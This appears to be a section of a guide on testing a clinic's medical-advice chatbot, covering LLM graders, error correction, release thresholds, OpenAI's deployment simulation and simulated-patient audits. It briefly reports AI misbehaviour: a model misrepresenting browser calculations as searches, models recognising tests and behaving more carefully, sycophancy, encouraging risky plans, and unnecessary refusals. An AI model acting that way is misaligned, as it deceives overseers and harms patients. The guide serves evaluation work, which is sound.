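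Language models may be less reliable at grading professional advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with explicit content such as violence. Different models also gave conflicting verdicts on the same answer. Those graders had no reference answer, but the clinic can give its grader the leaflet and the pharmacist's rule. The grader then only has to compare the chatbot's answer with them, which should be easier than judging whether advice is dangerous.

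Anthropic suggests letting the grader reply "unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate grader for each criterion. It also tells teams to read the answers as well as the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test. A researcher then found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected these faults and gave the model less restrictive scaffolding, the score was 95%.

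### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Before relying on the grader, the clinic compares the grader's verdicts with the pharmacist's. This comparison measures sensitivity (or recall), the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and specificity, the share of safe answers that it passes.

Overall agreement would be misleading. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that passes everything agrees with the pharmacist 99% of the time but misses every harmful answer.

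In the invented example, the pharmacist has already read 1,200 answers from the earlier replays, of which 60 were harmful. The grader flags 54 of the 60, a sensitivity of 90%. It passes 1,123 of the 1,140 safe answers, a specificity of 98.5%.

The clinic then runs the grader on a large sample of live answers about missed doses, and it flags 2% of them. These include harmful answers that the grader caught and safe answers that it flagged by mistake:

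flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic, this is (0.02 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1), or about 0.6%. In 10,000 answers, about 56 would be harmful. The grader would flag 51 of those and 149 safe ones, so about three in four flags would be false alarms.

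*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) contains a real example of this imbalance. A person checked a model's verdicts on 855 answers from AI agents with memory. The model missed only 2 of 177 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. As a result, it flagged 34% of the answers as unsafe, while the person labelled 21% unsafe.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, long used for medical screening tests, to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test answers and the human labels. Uncertainty from the human labels is easy to forget. With 17 false flags in 1,140 safe answers, the clinic's specificity could plausibly be from 97.6% to 99.1%. That range alone would put the true rate anywhere from 0 to about 1.2%, however many live answers the grader reads.

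To use an expert's time well, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. When failures are rare, these are usually the safe answers, because even a small error in the estimated specificity can be as large as the failure rate.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if a team measures a grader's errors on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that on a set of biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 1.09 for those from Gemma 3. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, and near that value the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small errors become large ones. In one comparison, the corrected result favoured the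 wrong model with high confidence. The clinic's 1,200 labelled answers all concern one question, and 1,000 came from one version of the model, so the pharmacist should label a new sample when the clinic changes models or adds tests on other subjects.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a failure rate by combining a few expert labels with many from a grader. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's rate of unsafe answers is above a chosen limit, allowing for the grader's mistakes. That question is closer to what a team has to decide before a release.

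### How many failures should stop a release

After the repairs, the clinic replays the repaired context 300 times, and the pharmacist finds no harmful answers. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The clinic has decided to tolerate 0.1%, or about one harmful answer a year if 1,000 patients a year asked the question. Showing that the chatbot meets that limit would take about 3,000 clean replays. A regression test with 300 replays is only meant to warn the team when the failure rate has clearly risen.

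Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.1%. The chance that all 300 answers are safe is 0.999 to the power of 300, or 74%. If one harmful answer fails the build (the version awaiting release), the clinic will get a false alarm in 26% of runs. Requiring more harmful answers before the build fails reduces false alarms, but the test then misses more real problems.

| Harmful answers needed to fail the build | False alarms at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of catching a rise to 1% |
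|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 58% |

All three rules would almost certainly catch a return to the original 9%, so the choice matters mainly if the fault only partly returns.

A suite that grows by a few tests after each complaint may come to contain hundreds. If it has 500 tests and each fails at three harmful answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is about 83%, even if every true rate is within the limit. Engineers who see a false alarm in most runs will soon ignore the alarms.

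The clinic can solve this by rerunning each failed test with 1,000 new replays and blocking the release only if at least five are harmful. At a true rate of 0.1%, a rerun reaches five about 0.4% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the suite falls below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the rerun confirms the problem 97% of the time. Together, the two steps catch a rise to 1% about 56% of the time in a single run, and about 96% of the time within four weeks if the clinic runs the suite weekly. The reruns add little work, because usually fewer than two tests per run need one, while the suite itself takes 150,000 replays.

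These figures assume that every answer counted as harmful is harmful. With a specificity of 98.5%, the grader would wrongly flag four or five of 300 safe answers. If those flags were counted unchecked, a chatbot that gave only safe answers would fail the three-answer rule more than four times in five. The pharmacist therefore has to confirm the flags, which is manageable for one test but not for 500, which would produce about 2,250 false flags per run. A second grader that reads only the flagged answers could help. If it removed 19 in 20 of the false flags, the pharmacist would have about 110 false flags to read. The clinic would have to check that it didn't also remove many real ones.

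For advice that could kill someone, even one harmful answer in 1,000 may be too many. Proving a much lower rate takes so many replays that the clinic would do better to show the leaflet's exact words instead of the model's paraphrase.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A regression test covers a fault that the team already knows about. To look for new faults, a developer can replay a large sample of ordinary conversations on a new model before releasing it. OpenAI described this method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* and in a longer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

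The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated system searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The developer uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later check the forecast against real conversations. OpenAI applied the method to four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

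The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, a forecast might be 15 in 100,000. OpenAI compared the forecasts with its usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content had changed by at least half between versions. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

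For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI revised its forecasts after releasing GPT-5.4 but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

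None of the 20 categories covered wrong medical advice. The closest were mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and for all three the previous model's rate predicted the real rate better than the simulation did. For emotional reliance, the simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A clinic's tests could be wrong for the same reason if its staging system differs from its live chatbot.

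The simulation also avoids a problem with artificial tests, which models can often recognise and may answer more carefully. When asked to classify conversations as real or as tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all of the traditional tests. This is a good reason to build regression tests from real sessions and leave the patient's untidy wording in them.

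OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A fault can be this rare overall and still be common among people who ask a particular question. If one message in 20,000 asked about a missed dose of medicine A and 9% of the answers were harmful, about one message in 222,000 would get a harmful answer. A general simulation would probably miss the clinic's fault, but a test of that one question would find it within a few dozen replays.

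Outsiders can try the method with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is close enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones. With that many conversations, a fault has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The forecasts were much worse for faults connected with tools and long tasks, which seldom appear in WildChat. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, so it is also a poor source for faults that develop slowly.

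An operator can test a new model on its own traffic if its patients have agreed. A clinic that receives 2,000 questions a day could replay a month's worth, about 60,000. It would then have a good chance of seeing any fault that affects at least one answer in 20,000.

### Simulated patients

Both the frozen context and OpenAI's simulation test one reply at a time. If the complaint is that a chatbot encouraged someone over many turns, the team also needs to know whether a new version would let the conversation develop in the same way. Testing this requires the patient's messages to depend on the chatbot's replies.

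*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test of this kind for mental health. Psychiatrists wrote profiles of 30 users by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

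Concerning replies were common and became more frequent as conversations went on. They were most serious with users who had psychosis or mania. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average score, 1.02, but the simulated user and the grader were also Claude models. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. An operator should use a grader from a different developer at least once to see how much the scores depend on the choice of grader.

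A single reply often affected later ones. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unedited copy, and the difference was still measurable five turns later. A regression test could therefore start just before the first bad reply, where a fix is likely to help most.

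In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the study relied on simulated users and an automated grader without enough checking by people. The researchers then had 27 clinicians rate 488 exchanges, and the clinicians mostly found the simulated users believable. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a clinician's, and two clinicians' scores had a correlation of 0.41. The grader was about as good as one more clinician, but both correlations are modest, so a score for any single reply means little. Averages over many conversations are more reliable. Microsoft, which makes a chatbot that was not among the nine, funded the clinicians' ratings and employs the senior author.

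The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, and a conversation ended when one occurred, so the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the memory, system prompts and filters of the public apps. Another reviewer pointed out that ten turns are far fewer than the thousands of messages that some people in distress exchange with a chatbot.

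An operator can copy the method on a small scale. After a complaint like the one about Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine, it could write a profile of a patient who wants to stop taking a drug and mentions new symptoms every few turns. Because each conversation takes a different course, the operator should run the profile dozens of times on both the old and new versions of the chatbot and compare how often each approves of stopping the drug.

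### Blocking rules and gradual release

A test only protects patients if someone acts on the result. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block its update to GPT-4o. Anthropic did have relevant evaluations before it reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026. They showed slightly worse results and much shorter waiting times with less reasoning. The company made the change anyway and reversed it a month later, after users complained. Accepting that trade may have been reasonable on the evidence, but the case shows why a team should decide before it sees the results how much loss it will accept.

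The clinic could use three levels of response to test results. A confirmed rise in harmful dose advice blocks the release, and only the pharmacist in charge can overrule the block, in writing. A rise in unnecessary refusals delays the release until someone has read the refused questions. A change in tone or length goes into the release notes. These rules should apply to every change that can affect an answer, including new leaflets and filter settings. To save money, the clinic can run the retrieval tests and a few dozen others after each edit, and the full suite weekly and before each release.

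Releasing the new version to a small share of patients first limits the harm from anything the tests missed, but it is less useful for detecting rare faults. Suppose the clinic uses the new version for 5% of its 2,000 daily questions, and one question in 100 is about a missed dose. The new version would then answer about one such question a day. If it failed 1% of the time, the clinic would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A week of gradual release can reveal faults that affect many conversations, such as garbled text or missing history, but the clinic has to rely on its replays to detect harmful advice about missed doses.

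### Monitoring and retiring tests

A chatbot's behaviour can change between releases. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from that model to the next, partly because the system prompt and other settings changed. The clinic should therefore have its grader read a random sample of live answers every week, correct the flagged rate for the grader's errors, and look into any clear rise. It can also count how often the product filter fails to recognise a medicine, which needs no grader and would give early warning of problems with the search.

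Patients' reports are still necessary, because tests and graders mainly catch problems that someone has anticipated. Few patients report a bad answer, and those who do seldom know the cause. When a new complaint resembles an old one, the team should check whether the existing test would have caught it. If the test passes while patients still get the bad advice, the test is too narrow or staging no longer matches the live system.

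Each test needs an owner. At Anthropic, a central team maintains the testing software, while subject experts and product teams write most of the tests and run them. In a clinic, an engineer could maintain the software and the pharmacist could maintain the rules for what counts as a pass.

A regression test is supposed to pass, so a year of passes is no reason to retire it. But the answer it expects may go out of date. If the manufacturer of medicine A changes its advice on missed doses, the correct answer will fail the old pass rule, and an engineer might change the chatbot until it gives the outdated answer. The clinic can prevent this by recording the leaflet's version in the test and having the pharmacist review the rule whenever the leaflet changes.

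The clinic can retire a test when it no longer offers advice on the medicine, or when another test covers the same fault with better questions. It can run tests for minor faults that were fixed long ago monthly instead of weekly. Whoever removes a test should record the reason and keep a copy of the test with the original incident record, so the team can restore it if the same complaint comes in.
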